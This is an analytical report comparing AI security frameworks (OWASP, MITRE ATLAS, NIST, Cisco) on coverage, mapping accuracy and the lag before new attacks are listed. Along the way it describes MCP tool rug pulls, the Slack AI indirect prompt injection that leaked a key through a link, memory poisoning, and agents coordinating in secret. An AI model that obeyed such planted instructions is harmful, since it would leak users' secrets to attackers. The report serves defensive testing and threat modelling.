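1. The user's application, called the host, opens a connection to an MCP server, which offers one or more tools.
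2. The server sends each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and the inputs it accepts.
3. The host gives this information to the model, which chooses a tool by reading the descriptions.
4. The server runs the tool and returns the result, which the model also reads.

The protocol doesn't restrict what a tool's description can contain. Someone who controls a description can therefore add instructions to it, a form of indirect prompt injection, and the model may follow them even if it never uses the tool.

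A malicious server can also change a tool's description after a company has approved the tool. Suppose a company reviews a calendar tool and approves it for the mail assistant. A month later, the server sends a new description with an instruction for the model to include private messages in every calendar request. Security researchers call this a "rug pull". MCP doesn't require servers to prove their identity or to show that a tool hasn't changed since the company approved it.

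A server can carry out a rug pull in two ways that require different tests. If it changes a tool's description, the host can detect the change by comparing the new text with a saved copy. If it changes only the program behind the tool, the description will still match, so the tester would have to repeat the original review or watch what the tool does with the data it receives.

MCP-38 is a list of 38 threats to the protocol, and the rug pull is number 16. Shen and colleagues made the list by asking what an attacker could control, forge or exhaust in each part of the protocol. They kept only threats for which they found evidence of a successful attack, in a laboratory or in real use. This rule makes MCP-38 more cautious than the list of 193 threats, but it also excludes attacks that nobody has tried yet.

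Shen and colleagues found that the rug pull, in which a tool's description changes after approval, has no precise match in OWASP's agentic list. Several entries cover different stages and results of the attack, but none is specifically about a change after approval. The rug pull is a supply chain attack because the tool comes from an outside supplier. It can also become goal hijack if the new description redirects the agent, or tool misuse if the agent then sends data through a tool it was allowed to use.

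The gap around "rug pull" attacks is mostly in naming. According to Nguyen and colleagues, OWASP's supply chain guidance for agents (ASI04) includes pinning a tool to a fingerprint of its approved content, and introducing updates in stages with tests for changed behaviour. Pinning addresses a changed description, and staged testing addresses a changed program. A company that applied both would have a good defence even if it didn't know the term "rug pull", but a tester who searched the list for that term could miss the guidance.

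### OWASP's own list for MCP

OWASP also publishes an MCP Top 10, which MCP-38 leaves out of its comparison of frameworks. OWASP's guidance may therefore cover threats that are missing from its LLM and agentic lists.

Krakauer and Schaad (2026) checked the MCP list against STRIDE in *Where Does MCP Security End?* and found no entry for denial of service. MCP-38 does include attacks that trap an agent in a costly loop, as the malicious tool server in *Beyond Max Tokens* did. OWASP's LLM list covers the risk under unbounded consumption, but a developer who consults only the MCP list won't find it.

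Krakauer and Schaad also sorted the ten entries by whether someone could fix them in the server, in a gateway that oversees several servers, or only in the protocol itself. They tried the results on a file-transfer server. Controls that a developer could check with an ordinary software test, such as rejecting expired logins, worked, but filters against prompt injection failed. This was a single case study in which the researchers themselves took part, but the result fits the NCSC's warning about prompt injection. The sorting also suggests that a gateway is a sensible place to check for changed tools, since one server has no access to what the others send.

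Teams that combine MCP lists need to check which list a label such as MCP06 comes from. OWASP's top ten uses these labels, and so does an unrelated top ten in *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of MCP servers on the public internet.

| List | What number 6 refers to |
| --- | --- |
| OWASP MCP Top 10 (MCP06) | A weakness that only a change to the protocol can fully fix |
| *Exposed by Design* (MCP06) | A server that passes a tool's inputs unsafely to another system |
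| MCP-38 (MCP-06) | A failure to keep different users' data apart |

Many known MCP flaws are ordinary software errors. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) analyses 24 published vulnerabilities and finds that most involve a tool's inputs reaching the operating system without proper checks. Conventional security testers know how to look for these. *MCP-DPT* (2026) finds that defences concentrate on the tools themselves, with much less protection for the host that coordinates them and the registries from which people download servers. A rug pull exploits this kind of supply-chain weakness.

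### Which agent designs have researchers tested?

A guide can hardly recommend a proven test for an attack that nobody has studied. Two surveys from September 2026 help show where the research is limited.

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of agent security and looked closely at 22 that carried out attacks and released some of their materials. Sixteen of the 22 tested single agents and six tested multi-agent systems. Ten of the 11 benchmarks the paper examined were for single agents.

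The six multi-agent studies covered these designs, and most covered more than one:

| Design | How the agents work together | Studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collaborative | Agents debate or solve a task as equals | 5 |
| Hierarchical | One agent gives tasks to others | 4 |
| Pipeline | Each agent passes its work to the next | 4 |
| Dynamic or graph-based | Roles or connections can vary with the task | 1 |

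Results from one design don't transfer reliably to another. In one of the six studies, agents arranged in a chain were especially vulnerable to an attacker who altered their messages. In another, chains were among the designs that leaked the least private information. These findings don't conflict, because the studies gave the attacker different powers and measured different kinds of harm. The evidence doesn't support naming any one design as the safest in a framework.

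The survey also shows that tool attacks have been studied mainly against single agents. Two benchmarks test MCP directly. MCP Security Bench has 2,000 attack cases, and MCPTox has 1,348 based on 45 live servers. Baek and colleagues' classification lists tests of tool poisoning (which includes rug pulls) and tool impersonation only in single-agent systems. No study in this sample tested what happens when one agent reads a poisoned description and another can act on it.

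These counts leave out studies that released no materials, and Baek and colleagues warn against using them to measure the whole field. Yang and colleagues searched specifically for multi-agent research and found 44 works whose main purpose was to evaluate security, so multi-agent systems are less neglected than the six studies suggest.

The larger problem is that many of those 44 works didn't test whether having multiple agents, or the relationship between them, made a difference. In 21 of them, the attack could also have been tried on a single agent, but only six made that comparison. The other 15 showed that an attack worked against a group, but not that the group made it worse. Thirty-six works, including some of those 21, studied effects that depend on relationships between agents, but only 12 varied the relationship. A framework that cited works that lack these comparisons as proof of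 a special multi-agent threat could be describing an ordinary prompt injection.

In 42 of the 44 works, the tests also used a closed group of agents that stayed the same throughout. The other two let the system create a limited number of new agents under one administrator. Yang and colleagues also found less work on recovery than on prevention. Removing a compromised agent may not be enough if other agents have already copied its false information into their memories.

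The table applies these findings to five threats.

| Threat | OWASP's guidance | Research | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A tool changes after approval | Relevant controls, but no precise entry in the agentic list | Demonstrated against single agents | Guides, for the name; evidence, for groups of agents |
| Harmless-looking pieces combine into a harmful request | Not covered by the multi-agent guide in August 2025 | Demonstrated, with tests of the pieces alone and together | Guides |
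| Agents coordinate in secret | Not covered by the multi-agent guide in August 2025 | Several demonstrations | Guides |
| One agent gradually changes another's goal | Partly covered as goal hijack | Little direct evidence of lasting changes | Evidence |
| Unknown agents join during a task | General advice on identity and communication | No test with independently managed agents among the 44 works | Evidence |

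OWASP could fill the gaps in the guides now with attacks that researchers have already published, but the evidence gaps need experiments first. The last evidence gap matters most to companies whose agents deal with customers' or suppliers' agents. These companies can follow OWASP's advice to authenticate every agent, but there is little published evidence of how well that works once an outsider's agent has been let in.

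## Do vendor frameworks fill the gaps or add another list to map?

Some security vendors have responded to gaps in the public frameworks by publishing their own. Cisco released its Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework in December 2025 as an alternative to combining guidance from MITRE, NIST and OWASP. It names several attacks that the older lists lack, but Cisco overstates how much those lists leave out. Users of the framework still need mappings to the older lists.

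### What Cisco's framework contains

The framework has four levels. An objective is what the attacker wants, a technique is a method, a subtechnique is a variant of that method, and a procedure is the exact steps and tools. For example, the objective Goal Hijacking includes a technique for attacks through images and sound, and one of its subtechniques is Audio Command Injection.

Chang and colleagues list 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, but they leave out most procedures because these change too quickly to catalogue. Testers therefore usually have to design their own tests for the attacks listed.

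Of the 112 subtechniques, 25 are categories of harmful content a model might produce, such as hate speech, profanity and unauthorised legal advice. Because these are not ways to attack a model, only the other 87 subtechniques are comparable with the entries in ATLAS.

Cisco also maintains more specialised lists that link back to the main one. According to Cisco's *The New Baseline for AI Security*, they cover 14 threats to the Model Context Protocol, 17 to A2A (a protocol for communication between agents) and 22 to the supply chain.

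### Are the claimed gaps real?

Chang and colleagues claim that the older frameworks have gaps in areas including content safety, multimodal attacks and agent coordination. The table compares their main claims with the current editions of those frameworks. The current edition of ATLAS is the July 2026 release, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026).

| Cisco's claim | What the framework contains | Assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
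| ATLAS lacks content safety | No list of harmful topics, but a mitigation that includes screening prompts and outputs for harmful content | Mostly true, but such a list is outside its purpose |
| ATLAS lacks multimodal attacks | A technique that includes hiding instructions in an image's pixels or an audio file's metadata | Wrong |
| ATLAS lacks agent orchestration | Techniques for attacking agents' tools and memories, and for prompts that copy themselves to other models | Overstated |
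| ATLAS doesn't prescribe controls | A catalogue of voluntary mitigations | True only in the sense that nobody has to adopt them |
| OWASP lacks content safety | An entry for misinformation, which Cisco counts as harmful content | Overstated |
| OWASP only partly covers multi-agent systems | Entries for communication between agents and cascading failures, but none for secret coordination | Fair |
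| NIST gives too little operational detail | Attack classes in its taxonomy and general advice in its risk framework | Fair |

Some of these claims were already doubtful when Cisco made them. ATLAS's technique for hidden instructions dates from March 2025, although MITRE revised the entry in 2026 and may have added the passage on images and audio then. MITRE says ATLAS had 26 mitigations by September 2025.

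Other claims have become less accurate as ATLAS has grown. It had 66 techniques in September 2025 and 101 by May 2026, excluding subtechniques, according to AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026). In February 2026, *AI Security at Cisco and Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework* (Chang, 2026) repeated the original ratings unchanged.

Cisco's own mappings also conflict with its ratings. Cisco rates ATLAS "No" for multi-agent systems and tools, but the slides in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Generative AI and Agentic* (O'Brien, 2025) map Cisco's entry for leaking data through an agent's tools to an ATLAS technique. The slides also map attacks through images, audio and video to an OWASP entry, although Cisco rates OWASP "No" for multiple modalities. Both "No" ratings could be defensible if "Partial" required more than one loose match, but Cisco gives no scoring rule.

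Cisco's criticism of other frameworks' controls also applies to its own framework. Chang and colleagues write that OWASP's lists are hard to use for choosing mitigations, but they acknowledge that the first release of Cisco's framework doesn't comprehensively map objectives to controls.

### What the framework adds

A better test of the framework is whether it includes attacks that other researchers found missing from other frameworks. The assessments below rely on the names and definitions in Cisco's December report.

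| Attack missing or hard to find in an older framework | Closest Cisco entry | Does it fill the gap? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tool changes after a company approves it | Dependency Replacement / Rug Pull | Yes |
| An attacker splits a harmful task between models | Multi-Agent Jailbreak Collaboration | Probably |
| Injected text imitates a trusted source | Identity Obfuscation, which includes false identity claims in prompts | Partly |
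| Fine-tuning reverses a model's safety training | Malicious adapters, in the supply chain list | Partly |
| Agents coordinate in secret | None by name | No |
| Property inference | Membership Inference | No |
| Someone recovers the prompt behind a generated image | System LLM Prompt Leakage | No |
| Rowhammer | Weight Reconstruction | No |

The framework does best on tools and agents, but its list has no entry for collusion between agents, which Chang and colleagues mention as a risk in their abstract. The framework does little to fill the privacy and hardware gaps.

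Cisco's clearest addition is eight subtechniques for multimodal attacks, which use images, audio, video or a combination. One technique, Fusion Payload Split, appears to cover an attack divided between inputs, such as a picture and a caption that are harmless separately. A company whose assistant accepts both images and text could use these entries to find tests it had not considered.

### How good are the mappings?

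According to its web page, Cisco's *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework* maps to four lists: NIST's taxonomy, ATLAS, and OWASP's two lists for LLM and agentic applications. Chang's slides show the mappings for ten attacks on model files and their supply chain. All ten have matches in OWASP and ATLAS, but four have none in NIST's taxonomy.

Several of the matches look wrong:

- **Malicious packages** match OWASP's improper output handling. OWASP's supply chain entry is much closer.
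- **Backdoors** match OWASP's vector and embedding weaknesses, which concern the search for documents. The obvious match is data and model poisoning.
- **Weight reconstruction** has no NIST match, although NIST's taxonomy includes model extraction. Its ATLAS match is Manipulate AI Model, which is about changing a model, not stealing one.

These mistakes would spread if people used Cisco's framework to connect the older lists. Cisco maps malicious packages to both OWASP's improper output handling and ATLAS's AI Supply Chain Compromise. Anyone who linked those two entries as a result would conclude that testing an application's outputs was relevant to a compromised supplier.

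The codes are also unreliable. In Chang's slides, code 9.1.3 means unauthorised network access in one table and code obfuscation in another. Cisco's mappings for agentic risks use OWASP codes that begin with "AAI" and run to at least 15, but OWASP's published list runs from ASI01 to ASI10.

### The case for one framework

The main argument for a single framework is that everyone involved in security could use the same terms. Cisco suggests that executives discuss objectives, security managers choose techniques, and engineers work on subtechniques. A scanner that finds a hidden instruction in a tool's description can label the problem "Tool Poisoning", and both the engineer's report and the executive's summary can use that label.

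A single framework could also reduce duplicate work. A company that tests its mail assistant with a planted instruction could run the test once and file the result under one Cisco entry, instead of preparing separate evidence for OWASP, ATLAS and NIST. This would work only if customers and auditors accepted that entry, and many still ask for the older frameworks.

Cisco's strongest argument is that attacks and harmful content are connected. Attackers often use a jailbreak to obtain a particular kind of content, and a model may resist the same jailbreak for one topic but not another. Chang and colleagues therefore recommend testing jailbreaks and content categories in combination. Their five jailbreak subtechniques and 25 content categories make 125 combinations, which a company might miss if separate teams tested jailbreaks and content. Integration improves testing in this case but doesn't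 reduce the amount of it.

However, a shared vocabulary doesn't require a new framework. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, has found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or treat them as a checkbox exercise. It suggests ATLAS, an existing framework, as a remedy.

### The case for separate lists

The older lists differ partly because developers, red teams and researchers use them for different work. Cisco's levels let each reader choose how much detail to read, but more detail about an attack doesn't show a developer how to prevent it.

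Putting everything in one framework doesn't remove overlap either. In Cisco's list, an attack that plants false information in an agent's memory could fall under Memory System Persistence or Memory System Corruption. Chang and colleagues assign each technique to one objective but acknowledge that many techniques serve several.

Separate upkeep also limits the effect of one publisher's decisions. Before Cisco introduced its current framework, it had another list, *The AI security and safety taxonomy*, with mappings to OWASP and ATLAS. Anyone who had built a crosswalk to that list would have had to revise the crosswalk.

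Each added list increases the number of possible crosswalks. Four lists form six pairs, and adding Cisco's makes ten. A central table, such as OWASP's crosswalk, needs fewer mappings, but it can produce the same false chains as Cisco's framework if its matches are loose.

Commercial interest is another reason for caution. Cisco describes its framework as vendor-agnostic, but has built it into AI Defense, a product it sells. Axios' *Cisco lays out new framework for securing AI* (2025) reported that Cisco was mapping the product to the framework at launch. Cisco therefore has an incentive to emphasise threats that its product detects. There is no direct evidence that this influenced its choice of entries, and it publishes the framework and several related scanners openly.

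Vendors have also contributed to the older lists. Cisco says it helped develop the standards it maps its framework to. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, worked with MITRE on the first 14 agent-focused techniques and subtechniques in ATLAS. But MITRE controls ATLAS, so other vendors can use those entries without adopting a competitor's framework.

Google's approach falls between Cisco's and Zenity's. Its Secure AI Framework began as a company framework, but the framework's risk map is now at the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. Cisco has aligned that map with another of its taxonomies, which covers the domains of AI security. Shared ownership makes a vendor's work easier for competitors to adopt, although the coalition's members still have products to sell.

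Cisco is also connecting its framework to other standards. It has become a technical contributor to AIUC-1, the standard for auditing and insuring agents. Chang, Anderson and colleagues match Cisco's entry for direct prompt injection to three AIUC-1 requirements, which cover third-party testing, detecting hostile inputs and filtering them, and they promise a full crosswalk. That should help companies find controls, but it also means the integrated framework needs another mapping table to be useful.

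For now, the case for separate lists is stronger. A company that already organises its tests around OWASP or ATLAS has little reason to switch to Cisco's framework, though it can still usefully check Cisco's entries for attacks its tests have missed, especially multimodal ones.

### Who draws up the comparison tables?

In Cisco's table, Cisco's own framework gets a "Yes" on all seven dimensions, and no other framework gets more than one. This is largely because five of the seven dimensions restate Cisco's design principles: content safety, unified integration, life-cycle scope, multi-agent systems and tools, and multiple modalities. The table therefore mostly measures how closely each framework resembles Cisco's.

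The calculation below shows the effect, counting "Yes" as 1, "Partial" as 0.5 and "No" as 0. The corrected version changes three ratings to "Partial": ATLAS's ratings for agents and tools and for multiple modalities, and OWASP's rating for content safety.

| Version of Cisco's table | ATLAS | NIST taxonomy | OWASP | Cisco |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All seven dimensions | 29% | 57% | 36% | 100% |
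| All seven, with three corrections | 43% | 57% | 43% | 100% |
| Only AI security and supply chain | 75% | 50% | 75% | 100% |

ATLAS and OWASP score below NIST across all seven dimensions combined, but above it on the two that aren't Cisco's design principles. Cisco ranks first in every version of the comparison because it also assigned the scores. It rated itself "Yes" for multi-agent systems and tools, even though the same report promised a separate agentic taxonomy later.

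The scores don't always match the report's text. Chang and colleagues describe OWASP's coverage of content safety as limited but score it "No" in the table. They write that NIST's taxonomy puts less emphasis on managing the life cycle but give it a "Yes" for life-cycle scope. The second mismatch favours a rival, so carelessness, as well as bias, may explain some of the errors.

A similar problem affects academic work with no product to sell. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) presents a six-phase process for assessing AI systems, based on the STRIDE threat categories. A table comparing it with seven other frameworks and approaches lists a "key limitation" for each of the seven but none for STRIDE-AI.

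The STRIDE-AI paper criticises OWASP's list for covering only LLMs. It later acknowledges that STRIDE-AI is itself optimised for LLMs, doesn't yet cover multimodal attacks or reinforcement learning, and produces risk scores that depend heavily on the analyst's judgement. The table omits these limitations of STRIDE-AI.

The STRIDE-AI experiment doesn't support the ranking either. It tested 50 hostile prompts, three times each, on a chatbot built on Llama-3-8b, a small open model. The attack success rate fell from 80% to 15% after retrieved documents were cleaned up and marked as outside text. This is evidence that the two defences helped in that system, but it doesn't show that STRIDE-AI works better than OWASP's list or ATLAS, because nobody assessed the same chatbot with those.

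Each framework has a perfect record in its own table but wouldn't in the other's. STRIDE-AI would get "No" for multiple modalities in Cisco's table, and Cisco's framework could get the limitation that Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz give ATLAS, a lack of assessment steps. One criticism in STRIDE-AI's table, that NIST's risk framework gives little practical direction, also appears in the text of Cisco's report. That criticism is more credible because it doesn't depend on one publisher's choice of dimensions.

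A vendor's self-assessment is less biased when it uses someone else's list. Gray Swan's *MITRE ATLAS Coverage Map* (2026) rates the company's own testing and protection products against ATLAS. It reports direct coverage of 13 of 14 tactics and 83% of "key techniques", but only 6 of the 14 agent-related additions from October 2025. Gray Swan chose which techniques were "key", and it counted 14 tactics when MITRE's September 2025 release had 15. But it didn't choose the agent-related additions, and they revealed a weakness that Gray Swan might have left out of a table it designed itself.

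## How quickly do new attacks enter the frameworks?

Entry lag is the time between an attack's first public description and its appearance in a framework. For four well-known attacks on language models and agents, the lag was 6 to 11 months for OWASP and 8 to 16 months for MITRE ATLAS. NIST's taxonomy listed two of the four after 11 and 16 months, and its latest final edition omits the other two.

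### One example: the Slack AI leak

PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* describes a flaw in Slack AI, which answers employees' questions by searching their company's messages. An attacker could post an instruction in a public channel and wait for a colleague to ask the assistant about a secret key stored in a private channel. The search would retrieve both messages, and the assistant would follow the instruction by displaying a link that contained the key. If the colleague clicked the link, the key would go to the attacker's server.

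PromptArmor reported the flaw to Slack privately on 14 August 2024. Five days later, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient and that its assistant was meant to search public channels. The public disclosure came on 20 August, the date of a post about it by Willison (2024) under the same title. The ATLAS case study dates from 7 November 2025:

Entry lag = 20 August 2024 to 7 November 2025 = 444 days

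Counting from the private report would add six days, but MITRE couldn't have acted on a report that only Slack had seen.

The 444-day lag applies only to the case study. ATLAS had included the underlying technique, indirect prompt injection, since October 2023, ten months before the leak. A tester who consulted ATLAS in August 2024 could find the basic method, but not the sequence of steps used to steal the key. One of the eight steps in PromptRiskDB's copy of the case study covers stealing credentials. ATLAS may have had no good label for that step until September 2025, when MITRE added a technique for harvesting credentials from a retrieval store.

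The end date can be uncertain too, because ATLAS's data file records when MITRE created an entry, which may be well before readers saw it. For example, MITRE created the tactic Command and Control on 11 April 2024, but the update list it published in 2025 shows no updates between March and October 2024.

### Five attacks in three frameworks

The table below gives the month each publisher first listed an attack, with the lag in months in brackets. OWASP's column covers its main list and its separate guides for agents.

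| Attack | First public description | OWASP | MITRE ATLAS | NIST taxonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct prompt injection | September 2022 | August 2023 (11) | October 2023 (13) | January 2024 (16) |
| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | August 2023 (6) | October 2023 (8) | January 2024 (11) |
| Poisoning of an agent's memory | May 2024 | February 2025 (9) | September 2025 (16) | No entry in the 2025 edition (at least 30) |
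| Tool poisoning | April 2025 | December 2025 (8) | February 2026 (10) | No entry in the 2025 edition (at least 19) |
| Decoy problems that make a model reason at length | February 2025 | Broader entry already existed | Broader entry already existed | Broader entry, energy-latency attacks |

NIST released a draft of its next edition in November 2026. The two minimum lags end in that month because no final edition could have listed the attacks sooner.

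Several of these dates depend on judgement. The table dates prompt injection from September 2022, when Riley Goodside demonstrated it publicly and Simon Willison named it. PromptArmor credits Jon Cefalu with discovering the attack, but he first reported it to OpenAI in private. The table dates memory poisoning from Johann Rehberger's demonstration against ChatGPT, although a February 2023 paper on indirect injection by Kai Greshake and colleagues had already shown a stored injection that survived into a later session. Starting from that paper would nearly double ATLAS's lag, from 16 months to 31.

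The date tool poisoning entered ATLAS is similarly unclear. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, the February 2026 release added Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool, in which the attacker offers a malicious tool to others. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* defines a separate technique, AML.T0110, in which the attacker compromises a harmless tool that the agent already uses, which is closer to a rug pull. Zenity places the lower-numbered AML.T0096 in the first update of 2026, so AML.T0110 is probably no older than that, which would make its lag at least nine months.

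In the last row, the lag depends on what counts as an entry. OverThink introduced the decoy problems in February 2025, after OWASP had published its entry on unbounded consumption, and ATLAS's Cost Harvesting was even older. The lag is therefore negative if a broad entry counts, but if only a description of the decoys counts, the attack may not have an entry yet.

The same question applies to poisoned memories and tools. If these are only new channels for familiar injected text, as Damianakis and Psounis argue, the frameworks have covered them since they first listed indirect prompt injection. That view is reasonable for classifying the text, but less so for planning tests. A tester who plants an instruction in an email and checks only the next reply will not find out whether the assistant stores the instruction and acts on it a week later.

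### Why a simple average understates the lag

The obvious summary is to average the lags of the attacks that have entered a framework. For NIST, that means the two kinds of prompt injection:

(16 + 11) ÷ 2 = 13.5 months

This leaves out the attacks that NIST has taken longest to list. Including memory poisoning and tool poisoning at their minimum values gives a very different result:

(16 + 11 + 30 + 19) ÷ 4 = 19 months, at least

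Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They don't know how long those patients will live, but excluding them would make the disease look deadlier than it is. Survival analysis, the standard solution, counts those patients as having survived at least until the study ended.

Rowhammer, a memory-chip attack, has been a known way to steal model weights since 2021 but was still missing from ATLAS in July 2026, so its lag is at least 54 months. Adding it to the four ATLAS lags in the table (8, 10, 13 and 16 months) raises the average from about 12 months to at least 20. The exact average can't be calculated until ATLAS adds Rowhammer, but the median of the five lags is 13 months however long that takes.

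Average lags can also make a framework seem to be speeding up when it isn't. An attack first described in March 2026 can have entered ATLAS by August only if it took five months or less. Leaving out slower attacks from 2026 because they haven't entered yet makes that year's average lag look very short. The five attacks in the table are also well known, and obscure attacks probably take longer to enter.

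### How ATLAS has grown

The counts below exclude subtechniques.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 |
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 |
| September 2025 (v5.0.0) | 15 | 66 |
| November 2025 (v5.1.0) | 16 | 84 |
| May 2026 | 16 | About 101 |

MITRE launched the ATLAS website in June 2021, taking 14 of the catalogue's tactics and several of its techniques from ATT&CK (MITRE, *June 2021*, 2021). Four months later, it had added two case studies but no new techniques (MITRE, *October 2021*, 2021). *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the November 2025 figures, and CyberDefenders provides those for May 2026. MITRE released further versions in July and August.

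ATLAS gained 36 techniques in its first 51 months and about 35 in the next eight, or about six times as many per month. This growth rate doesn't measure how quickly MITRE notices attacks, because agents gave attackers new things to do and a catalogue also grows when its publisher splits one technique into several.

Outside help was another reason. Zenity had already published an open-source matrix of attacks on agents, and MITRE worked with Zenity to adapt the 14 techniques and subtechniques for ATLAS. Some of ATLAS's lag was therefore the time it took to bring in material from another public list. Relying on contributors can help a framework add the attacks they study faster, but leave it slow to add others.

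MITRE now also updates ATLAS more often. It lists updates in only 18 of the 53 months from June 2021 to October 2025, with one gap of seven months. Cunningham and Dotter report that ATLAS has since moved to monthly releases and made it easier for outsiders to submit techniques and case studies. An entry that is ready just after a release now waits about a month for the next one. Monthly releases don't shorten the time it takes to notice an attack, write it up and have MITRE review it.

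SesameOp entered ATLAS much faster than the Slack AI attack did. Microsoft described SesameOp, malware that received its commands through an OpenAI service, in November 2025. Zenity contributed a case study of it to the first ATLAS update of 2026, within four months of the disclosure. That is encouraging, but a single case that a contributor chose to write up may not be typical.

### Evidence levels and the OpenClaw investigation

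A framework that publishes quickly will include some attacks with little evidence behind them. Since September 2025, MITRE has labelled each technique with one of three levels of "maturity":

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident involving an AI system.

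The labels let MITRE publish a laboratory attack early without presenting it as an established threat. Users can filter the matrix by level. A small company might begin with the Realized techniques, while a developer of a new kind of agent would want the Feasible ones too, because attackers have had little time to target it.

The levels describe the strongest evidence for a technique, not how often attackers use it or how much harm it does. By MITRE's definition, one real incident is enough to rate a technique as Realized. A technique can also have a higher level than its subtechniques. For example, MITRE rates Acquire Public AI Artifacts as Realized but its subtechnique for collecting datasets as only Demonstrated.

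MITRE has a faster process for urgent cases. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight, became popular in January 2026. On 9 February, Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, announced the results of an investigation into security incidents involving it. The investigators worked in three steps:

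1. They matched the attackers' behaviour in each incident to ATLAS tactics and techniques.
2. They drew the order in which the techniques occurred.
3. They looked for "chokepoint" techniques on which the attackers relied.

A chokepoint is useful to defenders because blocking it can stop several attacks at once. For example, if every attack on a mail assistant depended on changing its configuration file, protecting that file would be more urgent than filtering one message.

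Cunningham and Dotter later described a first "Rapid Response Report" on emerging AI incidents, probably this one. A report produced this quickly relies on incidents that became public in an agent's first weeks. Those incidents may not be typical, so a technique that looks like a chokepoint in February could be one of many attack routes by summer. Such investigations also cover only products that attract attention.

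### OWASP's editions and the changing numbers

OWASP has published three main editions of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, in August 2023, November 2024 (the "2025" edition) and August 2026. The gaps were 15 and 21 months, so the short lags in OWASP's column depend on its other publications. For example, OWASP listed memory poisoning in a February 2025 guide to agent threats, which gives a lag of 9 months. The 2026 edition of the main list puts AI memory under vector and embedding weaknesses, SC Media reports. Counting only that edition, the lag would be 27 months.

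OWASP drew on thousands of real incidents for the 2026 edition, although the community's vote still counted for more. Incident data makes a list less dependent on fashion, but it favours older attacks, because a new attack has few recorded incidents even if it is easy to carry out and most systems are vulnerable. A ranking based on incidents alone would add an attack only after it had harmed enough people, so it makes sense for OWASP to keep the vote.

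Each edition also reassigned most of the list's numbers:

| Number | 2023 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM01 | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| LLM02 | Insecure output handling | Sensitive information disclosure | Sensitive information disclosure |
| LLM03 | Training data poisoning | Supply chain | Excessive agency |
| LLM04 | Model denial of service | Data and model poisoning | Supply chain |
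| LLM05 | Supply chain vulnerabilities | Improper output handling | Data and model poisoning |
| LLM06 | Sensitive information disclosure | Excessive agency | Unbounded consumption |
| LLM07 | Insecure plugin design | System prompt leakage | Misinformation |
| LLM08 | Excessive agency | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Hidden context exposure |
| LLM09 | Overreliance | Misinformation | Vector and embedding weaknesses |
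| LLM10 | Model theft | Unbounded consumption | Improper output handling |

Eight of the ten numbers changed meaning between 2025 and 2026. Only LLM01 and LLM02 stayed the same.

Because OWASP reused the old codes, mistakes in older crosswalks are hard to notice. A program reading an old table won't report any code as unknown. For example, a company's 2025 crosswalk might link LLM05, which then meant improper output handling, to a test of whether the mail assistant's replies can run a script. Someone reading the same row with the 2026 list would take that test as evidence about data poisoning. The company could then skip its poisoning tests, and its report would contain no visible error.

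Writing the year with the number, as in "LLM05:2025", prevents this confusion. Converting an old table to the new numbers is harder because some entries changed in content as well as position. For example, system prompt leakage became hidden context exposure, which also includes tool definitions and policy information that the application supplies to the model. A test that tries to extract the system prompt therefore covers only part of the new entry, and the people who maintain a crosswalk have to reassess that match.

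An attack can also lose its own entry. Model theft was LLM10 in 2023, but the 2025 edition made it part of unbounded consumption.

ATLAS handles this better because its techniques keep their identifiers when their names change. In September 2025, MITRE renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation but kept its number, AML.T0053. A crosswalk made before the change still points to the right entry, although its maintainers should check whether the match fits the new description.

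### NIST's draft and the ISO timetable

NIST published the previous edition of its adversarial machine learning taxonomy in March 2025, a few weeks before researchers described tool poisoning. NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition 20 months later, on 9 November, and is accepting comments until 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks on agents and adds an index of them alongside the general index of attacks. The new index should let crosswalks cite a particular attack on agents instead of the taxonomy as a whole.

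The new draft edition is Special Publication 2400-102, while earlier editions belonged to the AI 100-2 series. It also replaces "AI" with "SI", which NIST expands as "Super Intelligence". Despite the name, "SI systems" in practice covers the kinds of system that earlier editions called AI systems. The catalogue page for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026) lists chatbots, data poisoning and evasion among its keywords and describes the draft as building on the AI 100-2 series.

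The new term matters for crosswalks mainly because it can break searches. Someone who searches for "AI system" could miss relevant passages, and a program that compares documents by wording could treat unchanged entries as new. NIST may also revise the terms or the indexes after the comment period, so it is too early to replace references to the 2025 edition. A crosswalk can list the draft and its date in a separate column.

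International standards take longer still. ISO/IEC 27090, which gives guidance on security threats to AI systems, reached the Draft International Standard stage in 2025. At that stage, national standards bodies vote and comment on the text. If the comments require technical changes, a final draft goes to a second vote before publication. ISO allows up to three years for an ordinary project and reviews a published standard at least every five years.

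This process suits general duties, such as controlling who can change training data, better than it suits a list of current attacks, because the duties stay relevant when attackers change their methods. An attack described just after the main draft can be added only through comments, and if the editors miss it, it may have to wait for a revision.

### Speed, evidence and stability

A company that wrote its test plan from ATLAS in June 2025 would have found no technique for poisoning an agent's memory, although the attack had been publicly demonstrated more than a year earlier. Faster updates to ATLAS would have helped in that case, because attackers can read research as soon as it appears and try an attack before a framework lists it.

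An entry added quickly can be wrong or short-lived. Some attacks work only against one model, and the developer may fix the problem before most companies read about it. If a framework added a permanent entry for every such attack, testers would spend time on attacks that no longer matter, and coverage scores would change whenever the list grew. Waiting for a second demonstration prevents some of these entries, but it also delays entries for real attacks.

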